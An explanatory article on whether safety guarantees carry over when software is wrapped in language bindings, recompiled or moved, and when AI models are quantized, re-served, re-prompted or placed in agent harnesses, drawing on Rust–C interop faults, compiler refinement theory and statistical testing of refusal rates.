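# Do safety guarantees survive language bindings and deployment targets?

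## Guarantees, wrappers and deployment targets

In computing, a safety guarantee is a claim that a particular object, such as a library, compiler, sandbox or trained AI model, has a specified property under specified assumptions. Engineers sometimes prove the claim mathematically or build a tool that enforces it. For AI models, they mostly run tests and publish a score.

Users seldom run software in the form that someone checked. A Python programmer calls a C library through a layer of connecting code. A company that wants to run a language model on cheaper hardware downloads a compressed copy, and another company puts the same model inside a program that can send email and delete files. The processor, runtime or environment where the program or model finally runs is its deployment target, which the original engineers may never have tried. All these users would like to keep relying on the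 original guarantee. If a guarantee holds for one form of a piece of software, does it still hold after someone wraps that software in other code, compresses it or moves it to a different machine?

### Property, object, assumptions

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has validly reserved and not yet given back. *"Rewrite it in Rust" Considered Harmful?* (2023), a paper on programs that mix C and Rust, attributes 60 to 70 percent of vulnerabilities in browsers and operating-system kernels to memory-safety faults.

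Rust deals with the problem in its compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. The compiler rejects code that breaks Rust's rules about which parts of a program may use which memory, and for how long. The property guaranteed is memory safety, and the object of the guarantee is the compiled program. The guarantee assumes that the compiler has no bug that affects memory safety. It also assumes that passages marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the checks, are correct. Finally, it assumes that any C code in the same program follows Rust's memory rules, although the Rust compiler never checks that code. In conversation, people shorten this to "Rust is memory-safe", which leaves out the object and the assumptions.

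Claims about AI models have the same parts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one property is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic measured 94.67 percent on its API, the interface through which developers send requests to the model, and 99.53 percent on its consumer site, claude.ai. Both tests used identical weights, the stored numbers that define a trained model, but claude.ai added a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. This prompt included safety instructions. The object of the higher figure is therefore the model together with that prompt, and a developer who builds on the API without the prompt cannot rely on that figure. Both figures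 exclude the extra filters that Anthropic runs in production, so neither describes exactly what a customer gets.

### One library call, from Python into C

A binding is code that lets a program in one language call a library written in another. Bindings rely on a language feature called the foreign function interface, or FFI. Most languages design their FFI to connect to C. *Item 34*, a chapter of a guide to Rust, explains this partly by C's simplicity, since C has no garbage collection, exceptions or templates that the other language would have to support.

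The documentation for *ctypes*, a Python module for calling C libraries, gives an example that finds the letter "d" in the text "abcdef". It calls strchr, a C standard library function that takes a text's location and a character and returns the location of the first match.

The C library must be compiled before Python can load it. The last part of a compiler, the backend, produces machine code for one family of processors. The library on an Intel laptop and the library on a phone therefore come from different backends, and a bug in one backend may not exist in the other. Which library file Python finds also depends on the machine. On Windows, one easy way to load the C standard library gets an outdated version that may be incompatible with the one Python itself uses.

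Next the binding converts the arguments. Python integers have no fixed maximum size, but C's default integer type, int, usually has 32 bits, so *ctypes* truncates larger numbers to fit. For example, 4,294,967,301 arrives as 5. If the Python code checked the original number against a limit, that check doesn't apply to the number the C function receives.

The call follows a calling convention, which specifies where in the processor or in memory a function finds its arguments. Conventions differ between platforms. On Apple's ARM64 processors, functions that take a variable number of arguments follow a different convention from other functions, so a binding to such a function has to declare the types of its fixed arguments. On many other platforms the binding works without the declaration, so a programmer who tests only on those has no reason to notice that it is missing.

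Python's checks don't apply inside the C function. Python stops a program that asks for the tenth letter of a six-letter text, but C code reads from whatever address it receives. Python's documentation warns that there are "enough ways to crash Python" with the module.

A binding can also misinterpret the value that a C function returns. Unless the programmer declares otherwise, *ctypes* treats every result as an int, but strchr returns a memory address. In the documentation's example, the undeclared call gives 8059983, and the same call gives "def" once the programmer has declared the return type. The C library is the same in both cases, so even a proof that strchr is correct would not make the first result useful to the Python program. On a machine with 64-bit addresses and 32-bit ints, the conversion also discards half of the address.

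When a Rust program calls C, the build tools do not catch such a mismatch. *Item 34* explains that the compiled C library lists its functions by name, without their types, so the linker, which joins the Rust and C code, can check only that the names match.

### One chat request

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. When someone types a question into a chat assistant, software first combines the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new question into one sequence. The chat template defines how to do this, including which special control tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is.

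Templates are not interchangeable, even between models trained from the same base. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models trained from Mistral-7B. One model's template puts an opening and a closing tag around each user message, while the other's labels each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

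The format can also carry safety rules. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models on a format that ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. If an application puts its operator's rules in a user message, they rank lower than they would in a system or developer message.

The tokens then go to the inference engine, the core of the serving software, which is the set of programs that load a model's weights and answer requests with them. From the tokens and the weights the engine computes a logit for every entry in the vocabulary, 201,088 of them for the gpt-oss models. A logit is the score of one possible next token. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

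p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The engine picks a token, either the most probable one or one from a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next.

Two engines can round at different points or add the same numbers in a different order, which shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one is picked, and the two answers then continue from different text. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, changes the numbers more. OpenAI stores over 90 percent of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, and the file takes up 60.8 GiB. At 16 bits each, all 116.8 billion weights would need about 218 GiB. OpenAI ran the later stages of training with the weights already in this compact form. Often, though, an outsider quantizes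 a finished model, so the developer's test scores were measured on different weights.

Many providers also run filters, separate programs that check the request, the answer or both and can block them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents them as extra layers around a model that the company also trains to respond safely. A provider can change or remove a filter without changing the model. For instance, Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

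Assistants that take actions as well as answer questions need one more layer. A tool call is model output, in a fixed format, that requests an action such as a web search or a command on a computer. The model can only produce the request. An agent harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent, carries out the action, adds the result to the token sequence and runs the model again until a stopping rule applies. Many papers call this a "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the execution loop, but acknowledges that usage varies.

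Two harnesses around the same model can differ in their tools and permissions, in how much of the earlier conversation they keep, and in when they stop. Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions. Users only ever interact with a configuration, which is the full combination of weights, precision, serving software, prompts, filters and harness.

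### Broken assumptions and drift

Rust's memory safety and WebAssembly's isolation are enforced guarantees. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format for programs that run in browsers or on servers. A runtime translates the instructions for the local processor and confines each program to its own region of memory. This makes the runtime a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the code inside it from reading or changing anything outside. A correctness theorem is a proved guarantee, for example that a particular compiler's machine code always does what the source code prescribes.

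Guarantees like these have the form "if the assumptions hold, the property holds in every run". If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the program, which may work for years or fail within hours.

*"Rewrite it in Rust" Considered Harmful?* gives the example of a C function that takes the locations of two numbers and adds the second number to the first twice. If both locations are the same and the number there is 5, the first addition makes 10 and the second makes 20. Suppose someone rewrites the function in Rust, line for line. Rust forbids a mutable reference from overlapping with any other reference, so its compiler may assume that the two locations differ and merge the additions into one step that adds double the second number. Old C code that passes the same location twice can then get 15 instead of 20.

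Each compiler accepts its half without an error. The combination is undefined behaviour, an operation whose result the language's rules don't define, so the compiler may produce any result. If the program then uses the number as the size of a block of memory, a rewrite meant to improve memory safety can create a new memory fault. An assumption can also hold on one deployment target and fail on another. For example, the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) describes two critical sandbox escapes, neither of which affected the WebAssembly runtime's most heavily used compiler backend.

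AI developers mostly offer measured guarantees, such as a refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines) or a bias score (how far its answers lean on stereotypes). Each is measured on one set of prompts with one configuration. A refusal rate can fall sharply when an assumption breaks, for instance if the serving software applies the wrong chat template to every request. It can also fall slightly, say from 99 percent to 97, without any single broken assumption, because almost any change to the configuration shifts the model's output probabilities a little. The size of the change depends on the wrapper. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that one of three agent harnesses lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average, while the other two changed it by less than 2.

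Small drops in a measured rate are hard to detect. If the true rate is p and a test has n independent prompts, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.95 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point drop between two such tests could easily be noise. Small drops can still matter, because they compound over many requests. Anthropic's engineers use pass^k to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, which is p to the power k if the attempts are independent and have the same success rate p. By the same calculation, the chance that 200 harmful requests in a row produce no harmful answer is 37 percent if each request has a 99.5 percent chance of a harmless answer, and 13 percent if each has a 99 percent chance.

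Many products combine enforcement and measurement. A harness can require a person's approval before the agent deletes any file, and this rule holds whatever the model outputs, provided the agent can't bypass the check. Testing is needed to estimate how often the model asks to delete the wrong file. Likewise, code can ensure that a filter examines every answer, but only tests can estimate what share of harmful answers it catches.

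### The changes at issue

For ordinary software, the changes that could affect a safety guarantee are calling the code from another language, changing the compiler or processor underneath a sandbox, and surrounding a proved core with unproved code. For AI models, they include using different arithmetic on the same weights, quantizing the weights, changing the serving software, prompts or filters, and moving from chat to an agent harness. When someone other than the developer runs the model, the customer also has to find out whether the weights behind the model's name are the ones the developer tested.

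Responsibility for safety can pass to the people who deploy the software. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights for download, it called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card, because many other people would build and maintain the systems around the models. It added that some developers would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in OpenAI's API and products.

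## What it means for a guarantee to survive a change of form

What counts as survival depends on the kind of claim a guarantee makes. Even a compiler with no bugs can preserve the claim that a program never deletes a file but break the claim that it reveals nothing about the password, because the first is about each run separately and the second is about how runs compare with one another. A refusal rate is a third kind of claim, which testers estimate from a sample.

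### Properties of single runs

A run is everything a program does on one occasion. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of permitted runs. Program A has property P if every run that A can produce is in P, written Runs(A) ⊆ P.

In the formal sense, a safety property is one that any violating run breaks at an identifiable, finite point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. An example is "the program never writes to the network after reading a file." A liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer," requires something good to happen eventually, and at any finite point a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

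An hour-long test can catch a violation of a safety property (in the formal sense), but it can't refute a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because the answer might arrive a minute after the test ends. Adding a deadline, as in "every request gets an answer within one second", makes the claim a safety property, because an observer with a clock can see the violation.

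Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property, in the formal sense, and a liveness property. For instance, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops". Safety in the everyday sense often needs both. A crashed pacemaker never delivers a badly timed pulse, but the patient also needs well-timed ones.

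### Refinement

Specifications and programming languages often leave choices open. C, for example, lets the compiler choose the order in which a program evaluates the parts of some expressions. Program B refines program A if every run of B is also a possible run of A, so B may make some of A's open choices but may not do anything new. If A has P, then

Runs(B) ⊆ Runs(A) ⊆ P,

so B has P as well. The argument works for any property of single runs, and whoever proves the refinement needn't know which property a user will care about.

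Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, used this idea for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy also considered a looser standard, under which the compiled program only has to meet the application's own specification. If the specification is "print a prime number" and the source program prints 7, a compiled program that prints 11 would pass. This gives the compiler more room to optimize, but changing the application's specification could mean redoing the proof.

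CompCert's theorem applies only to source programs that never "go wrong", for example by dividing by zero. Suppose a program divides by zero and then ignores the result. An optimizing compiler may delete the useless division, and the compiled program then keeps running where the source program would have failed. Strict refinement would forbid this sensible optimization because it allows the compiled program to behave only in ways the source program can. Leroy therefore excluded programs that can go wrong, and the user has to establish separately that a given program cannot.

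Sometimes the compiled program can do things that the source language cannot describe. A real machine can run out of memory, but no program ever does in the source language of CakeML, another verified compiler. CakeML's theorem therefore shows only that the compiled program behaves like the source program unless and until memory runs out. A guarantee that the program never prints the password survives this change, but a guarantee that it eventually prints the result weakens to "it eventually prints the result or runs out of memory", which may not be good enough.

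*Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) generalizes such cases. The compiler's designer states which source runs correspond to which target runs. A source property P then becomes the set of target runs that correspond to at least one run in P. The choice of correspondence needs scrutiny, because one that matches every source run with every target run makes every compiler "correct".

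### Secrecy and other properties of all runs together

Refinement does not protect secrets. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that holds one secret bit and outputs one bit. The specification allows either output, whatever the secret is, so an implementation that always outputs the secret is a valid refinement.

| Secret bit | Outputs that the specification allows | Output of the implementation |
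| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Each run can be written as a pair (secret, output). The specification allows (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The implementation produces only (0,0) and (1,1). It refines the specification, which allows both runs, but anyone who sees the output now knows the secret. Under the specification, an output of 1 doesn't reveal the secret, because the run could be either (0,1) or (1,1). The implementation never produces (0,1), so an output of 1 means the secret is 1.

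Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and A satisfies it if Runs(A) ∈ H. Because this definition uses membership, whereas the definition for single runs uses the subset relation, the one-line argument for refinement no longer works.

Some hyperproperties do survive refinement, namely those that stay true of a set of runs when any of the runs are removed. One is a strict form of secrecy called observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look the same to the public at the start look the same throughout. Only a pair of runs can violate this, and removing runs never creates a new pair. The specification in the table fails the requirement even before refinement, because its output can vary while everything else public stays the same. Requiring observational determinism therefore gives a designer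 secrecy that survives refinement, but it also rules out harmless randomness that the public can see, such as variation in the order in which a system schedules its tasks.

Mantel (2001) restricted refinement to a set of operators that provably preserve limits on the flow of information. Compiler correctness still generally means ordinary refinement. Barthe (2026) points out in *Formalization of Security* that ordinary refinement doesn't preserve security properties. A compiler proved correct can also introduce timing leaks if the proof doesn't model how long each step takes.

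Requirements on averages are hyperproperties too. Clarkson and Schneider's example is "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second". If a system has one run that takes 0.4 seconds and another that takes 1.4, the mean is 0.9 seconds. Without the fast run, the mean rises to 1.4 seconds and breaks the requirement, although the system does nothing it couldn't do before. A refusal rate is similar, because no single answer can satisfy or violate "the model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests".

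### Code linked with hostile code

Ordinary compiler correctness is about whole programs, but much of the code people want to rely on is a library inside someone else's application. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, call the rest of the application the context. They write C[P] for the program made by linking a part P with a context C. P robustly satisfies a property if C[P] has that property for every context C, including a malicious one.

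A compiler robustly preserves properties if, for every part P and every property π, the following holds:

if C[P] has π for every source context C, then C′[P↓] has π for every target context C′.

Here P↓ is the compiled form of P, a source context is code in the original language, and a target context is code in the language the compiler produces. Target contexts can usually do more than source contexts. For example, a source language may forbid code outside a module from accessing the module's private data, but machine code can read and write any memory the process can reach.

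Abate and colleagues illustrate the danger with a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The source language may ensure that nobody can extract a server's private key through the library's interface. Suppose an engineer compiles the library and links it into a large C or C++ application that has a memory fault. An attacker can exploit the fault to read the key straight from memory, even if the compiler translated every line of the library correctly.

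Equivalently, robust preservation means that for every run an attacker can cause in the compiled program, some source context could have caused the same run in the source program. Ordinary correctness compares one whole source program with its compiled form and doesn't consider attackers. It is strictly weaker than robust preservation if whole programs count as parts and behave the same in any context. Without those conditions, neither criterion implies the other. Theorems about linking separately compiled parts typically assume that the other code came from the same source language or behaves as if it had, which may not be true of hostile machine code.

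A compiler can robustly preserve every single-run property and still leak secrets. Abate and colleagues proved this with a toy compiler that lets target contexts read a program's private variables. If an attacker's code reads the secret 7 and prints it, a source context that always prints 7 produces the same run without reading the secret. The compiler therefore meets the criterion, which allows a different source context for each run. To rule out this leak, a criterion has to require that one source context account for several runs with different secrets.

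Compilers can meet criteria that strong, at least in restricted settings. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves that the strongest criterion in Abate and colleagues' hierarchy holds for a method of compiling programs from F*, a language in which programmers write code together with proofs about it. The result assumes that the surrounding code passes the target language's type checker, so it doesn't cover arbitrary machine code.

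### Survival within a margin

It makes little sense to require a measured guarantee to stay exactly the same, because almost any quantized copy of a model has a slightly different refusal rate from the original, and the difference may be too small to matter. Let p_A be the original's true refusal rate and p_B the copy's, on the same population of harmful requests. The guarantee survives within a margin m if p_B > p_A − m, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Equivalence is the two-sided version, |p_B − p_A| < m, which also excludes a large rise. That would matter if the copy had started to refuse everything.

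Someone has to choose m, preferably before seeing the results and for a reason connected with how the model will be used. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 percentage points for the share of programming tasks solved, because the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model was 5.2 points. Its verdicts stay the same only for margins in the narrow range between 2.6 and 3.1 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes another approach, in which quantization counts as "statistically lossless" if the copy stays within the original's variation from run to run. For a safety rate, this has the odd consequence that a copy may depart further from the original when the original is more erratic.

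Developers often report instead that they found no significant difference, which is a much weaker result. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the copy refuses 90 of another 100. The number of failures has doubled, but a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 90 percent confidence interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 1, so the data are compatible with both no change and a serious loss. With fewer prompts, a finding of "no significant difference" would be even easier to obtain.

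Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes a meaningful difference until the data reject it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the upper margin, the other that it lies below the lower margin, and the tester may conclude equivalence only if the data reject both. In practice, the tester checks that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Drug researchers use this method to compare a new version of a drug with a reference version, and they require the interval for the ratio between the two to fall within 0.80 to 1.25.

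Developers of compressed models mostly don't. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none of them had declared a margin in advance. Singh also worked out how many test items such a claim needs when both models answer the same items. If d is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, the number is about

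n = 6.18 × d / m²,

for a test at the 5 percent level that has an 80 percent chance of success when the true difference is zero. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items.

In one of Singh's experiments, two 4-bit quantized versions of the same model answered 1,000 mathematics problems and scored 0.58 points apart. The second version got 9.1 percent of the problems wrong that the first had got right, and 8.5 percent right that the first had got wrong. The share of problems on which they differed, d, was therefore about 17.7 percent, and a margin of 2 points would have required 2,730 problems. This was the most extreme of eight cases, and Singh chose it as the illustration because it is easy to read, but gains and losses often cancel in this way. Among 1,707 comparisons from public test records, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy for the compressed model and the original, and in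 128 of those the two models got different items right. These comparisons measured accuracy, but the same cancellation could occur in refusals.

### Losses that an average hides

An average can also stay within its margin while protection falls sharply for one group of users. In a test with 950 English prompts and 50 Thai prompts, the original might refuse 99 percent in both languages, while the copy refuses 99 percent in English but only 79 percent in Thai. The copy's overall rate would be 98 percent, one point below the original's, so it would pass with a margin of 2 points.

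It is uncertain whether quantization does this to particular languages. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research from 2024 which found that quantization did the most harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that automatic metrics understated the harm. It also cites Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), who found no significant multilingual effect. Their study used one model and only automatic benchmarks, so it is weak evidence against the kind of harm the earlier research reported.

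### Three hundred tests without a failure

Sometimes no test fails. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. So 300 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that limit, a model that received a million such requests a day would fail about 10,000 times daily. The limit is approximately 3/n, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three.

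*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the 300 prompts were in Thai, the clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9 percent in Thai. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same limit for an AI evaluation method that made no false detections in 20 trials, and warns that the limit does not apply to kinds of cases the trials did not include.

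Clean results are especially weak evidence that a rare failure hasn't become more common. Suppose a change to a model doubled its failure rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares these rates for a test with 520 prompts. A clean result is 77 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it hardly distinguishes them. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, but a tester may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one request than from the first few.

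### From A to B

People who reuse software often reason that because A has property P and B is made from A, B also has P. This argument is invalid without at least four more premises, each of which can be false.

- The evidence about A covers the form of A that went into B. This premise fails if A's refusal rate came from tests with a system prompt or a filter that B lacks.
- P means the same thing for B as for A. For a compiled program that can run out of memory, "always finishes" may have changed its meaning. Measurements can shift as well. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a model's output, and its measured accuracy went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, although the output was the same.
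- The step from A to B preserves properties like P. Refinement preserves "never deletes a file" but can destroy secrecy. For a measured property, someone has to show that the loss stays within a margin, overall and in the subgroups that matter.
- B runs under the conditions that P assumes. The TLS library fails here once it shares memory with a faulty application. A model can fail here if users send it requests unlike those in the test. Kaur therefore requires that test inputs represent the inputs in deployment, and also that good results come from a general disposition and not from familiarity with the test's particular prompts.

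If a premise is false, B may still have P. Singh makes this point about the audit's 16 claims, several of which are "very probably correct" despite thin evidence.

One can also avoid the inference and examine B itself. Leroy describes two ways to do this for compiled code. A separate program, called a validator, can compare each compiled program with its source and reject any that it can't show to match. Alternatively, the compiler can attach a proof that its output has P, which the recipient can check without trusting the compiler. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the safety tests on B in the configuration its users will get.

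## Language bindings and the assumptions a compiler cannot check

Rust's compiler doesn't check the C code that a Rust program calls. It has only a declaration of each C function, written by a programmer or a tool, and it generates code assuming the declaration is true. A C library can follow the rules of C and still make the declaration false.

### What a declaration promises

Each value in a Rust program has one owner, and other code can borrow it through a reference. At any time, a value may have either one mutable reference, which can change it, or any number of immutable references, which can only read it. The compiler enforces this rule and rejects references that could outlast the value they point to.

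Rust also restricts the contents of memory. A bool, which stands for true or false, occupies one byte, but Rust allows only two of the byte's 256 possible bit patterns, 0 and 1. A string has to be valid UTF-8, the most common encoding for text. Because the compiler has already established these facts, the program doesn't check them again when it runs. The compiler also uses them to make the program smaller and faster.

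To call a C function from Rust, a programmer declares its name and the types of its arguments and result. The call must be in an unsafe block, where the programmer vouches for whatever the compiler can't check. After the call, the compiler treats the result as if Rust code had produced it.

The C code can also access all of the Rust program's memory, including data the program never passed to it. *Building Bridges* (Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Vec, Rust's growable array, which stores its own length. If the length happened to lie just before the array's contents in memory, a C function that wrote one position too early would overwrite the length. Rust would still check every index, but against the wrong length.

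### A fourth value in a three-valued type

Confining the C library to its own region of memory would prevent that overwrite, but not a fault that the same researchers describe in *Memory Safety is Merely Table Stakes* (2025).

Their example is a C function that prints a message in the background and returns a status. The C code defines the status as an enumeration, a list of named constants, with three members numbered 0, 1 and 2. The Rust binding declares an enumeration with the same three members. For the sake of the example, the C function returns a random integer, which C permits because its enumerations are only names for integers. In Rust, an enumeration is a type with a fixed set of values, and producing any other value is undefined behaviour.

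A Rust wrapper calls the C function until the status is no longer "pending", then stores the status and the message in a larger type, PrintResult, which has two forms. The Async form holds a status and the address and length of the text. The Sync form holds only the address of a C-style string, which has no stored length and ends at the first zero byte.

On a 32-bit machine, an Async result stores a status, an address and a length in four bytes each. A separate tag to distinguish it from the Sync form would take another four bytes, for a total of 16. Because a valid status is never 3, the compiler can leave out the tag and put a 3 in the status field to mark the Sync form. This optimization, called niche filling, reduces the size to 12 bytes.

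| Form | First four bytes | Next four bytes | Last four bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Async | Status: 0, 1 or 2 | Address of the text | Length of the text |
| Sync | 3 | Address of a C-style string | Unused |

If the C function returns 3, the wrapper stores an Async result with status 3, but the code that later reads it treats it as a Sync result. That code treats the text's address as a pointer to a C-style string and ignores the length. It may read past the end of the text searching for a zero byte, or the program may crash.

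The wrong read occurs in Rust code that the compiler accepted as safe. The C function only returned a number, so the fault occurs whether or not the C library can access Rust's memory. The fault may also stay hidden for a long time. Schuermann and colleagues note that compiler optimizations often happen to avoid a crash in simple cases like this, and Rust doesn't specify which number marks the other form, so a new compiler version could change the program's behaviour.

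The programmer could have avoided the problem by declaring the result as a plain C integer, for which every bit pattern is valid, and converting it to the Rust type only after checking it. Tools that generate declarations from C headers don't necessarily do this. In another of the researchers' examples, the standard generator, rust-bindgen, translates a C function that returns a bool into a Rust declaration that also returns a bool. Many C implementations define bool as an ordinary integer, so the function might return 2.

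A binding can also be right for one call and wrong for the next. *Building Bridges* describes a C encryption function that either writes the encrypted data to a new buffer or overwrites the original data, depending on one of its arguments. The declared types are the same in both cases. The Rust wrapper holds a mutable reference to the original data and then creates an immutable reference to the encrypted data. This is fine if the function used a new buffer, but if it overwrote the original, both references point to the same memory, which Rust forbids.

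### Faults in published libraries

Miri, an interpreter that checks a Rust program's memory accesses while running it, can detect many violations of these rules, but not inside C functions. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich, 2024) introduces MiriLLI, which combines Miri with an interpreter for LLVM code, an intermediate form that compilers for both Rust and C can produce.

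The study began with the 121,015 libraries that had a valid release on crates.io, Rust's package repository, in September 2023. Of these, 84,106 compiled without intervention. The researchers kept the libraries whose tests called C or C++ functions that MiriLLI could run, which left 9,130 tests from 957 libraries. They found 46 faults in 37 of those libraries. Thirty-two of the faults were in libraries with fewer than 100 downloads a day, but three were in libraries with more than 10,000.

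One of the three was in flate2, a compression library that the Rust project maintains and that averaged more than 130,000 downloads a day. The Rust code creates a data structure for a compression stream and passes the C library a mutable reference to it. The C library stores the address for later use, which is ordinary practice in C. Later, the Rust code makes a new mutable reference to the same structure and writes through it. Rust's compiler may assume that no code will use the old reference after that, but the C library reads through the address it stored. McCormack and colleagues fixed the fault by having the Rust code use a raw pointer for every access, because the borrowing rules for references don't apply to raw pointers.

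Of the 46 faults, 34 needed a change to Rust code, nine to the declarations in a binding, and three to the C or C++ code. The C libraries were therefore rarely incorrect by their own language's standards, and testing them alone would have missed most of these problems.

Six of the faults were handwritten declarations with wrong types. One declared a 32-bit integer where the C function takes a size_t, an integer type whose width depends on the processor, so the declaration was correct on 32-bit machines but wrong on 64-bit ones. Others left out a function's result or declared it as a 32-bit integer when it was a boolean.

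Some mismatches would have been hard to find by reading the source code. In one library, a C function set an 88-byte structure to zero, and the Rust code then treated the whole structure as initialized. But in the compiled C code, only the first 80 bytes reached Rust. The remaining eight were padding, which the C library never reads, so the compiler had removed the step that would have copied them, even though the researchers had turned optimizations off.

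The 37 faulty libraries are about 4 percent of the 957, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common such faults are. On average, 61 percent of the tests stopped at an operation that MiriLLI didn't support, and another 10 percent ran out of time. A test also reveals faults only in the code it runs. However, nine of the 46 faults were memory leaks, in which a program never releases memory it has finished using. A leak can exhaust a machine's memory but doesn't break memory safety.

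It is also unclear how much harm the faults did. By December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of them, and nobody had identified any as a security vulnerability. McCormack and colleagues did not test whether any of the faults changed the behaviour of a normally compiled program.

The researchers identified 2,516 libraries that declare C functions, 2.1 percent of the total, but 10.4 percent directly depended, in some version, on one of these libraries. A programmer can therefore write only safe Rust and still have C code in the finished program.

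### Two definitions of a fault

Seventeen of the 46 faults, including the one in flate2, count as faults only under a particular model of Rust's aliasing rules, which govern when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Rust has not settled these rules. Researchers have proposed two models, Stacked Borrows and the newer Tree Borrows, and some programs violate one but not the other.

C functions often walk through an array from a starting address. A Rust program might borrow the first number in an array and pass its address to such a function, which then moves on to the second number. Stacked Borrows forbids this because the program borrowed only the first number, while Tree Borrows allows it because both numbers belong to the same block of reserved memory.

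In 90 of the tests, code outside Rust broke Stacked Borrows. Under Tree Borrows, 59 of those 90 tests either passed or stopped at an operation that MiriLLI didn't support, so fewer than 59 might finish without a violation. Half of the 90 violations involved accesses outside the range the program had borrowed. McCormack and colleagues reported a violation of Stacked Borrows to maintainers only if it also broke Tree Borrows, so they would have reported more faults if they had applied only Stacked Borrows, the older model.

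One can reasonably argue for ignoring violations that have no visible effect, because the compiled program may do what its author intended and the rule it breaks may not be part of the final language. One reported fault involved using Rust's PhantomData type in a way that Rust's developers may yet permit.

The argument for fixing them is that the rules exist to define which optimizations the compiler may make. If Rust adopts a rule and a later compiler relies on it, a program that breaks the rule can start to fail even though its source code hasn't changed. For someone who wants a guarantee, I would not treat such a program as safe merely because it works now, since its memory safety depends on future compilers as well as its own code.

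### Disclosed faults in bindings to Python and OpenSSL

Many programmers use a binding library that wraps the unsafe code in a safe interface, rather than calling C directly. If that interface has a fault, a program written entirely in safe Rust can corrupt memory. PyO3, a library that connects Rust and Python, has had several such faults.

One involved text. A Rust string stores its length, while many C functions find the end of a string by looking for a zero byte. As RustSec's *Risk of buffer overflow in PyString::from_object* (2025) explains, one PyO3 function passed Rust strings to Python's C interface without making sure that they ended in a zero byte. Python could then read beyond the end of the string and include whatever it found there in an error message. Since version 0.24.1, PyO3 has made a copy of the string with a zero byte at the end, which costs a little time and memory on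 each call. (Strings also need translation when they pass between WebAssembly components.)

Another fault affected only some builds. PyO3 lets programmers define a class in Rust that extends a built-in Python type, such as list. According to RustSec's *Type confusion when accessing data from sublasses of subclasses of native types* (2026), if someone then defined a subclass of that class, PyO3 used the wrong type to find the Rust data, which corrupted memory. The affected builds were for Python 3.12 or later and used abi3, an option that lets one compiled extension work with several versions of Python. Testing the same classes without abi3 would not have revealed the fault. Version 0.28.2 fixed it.

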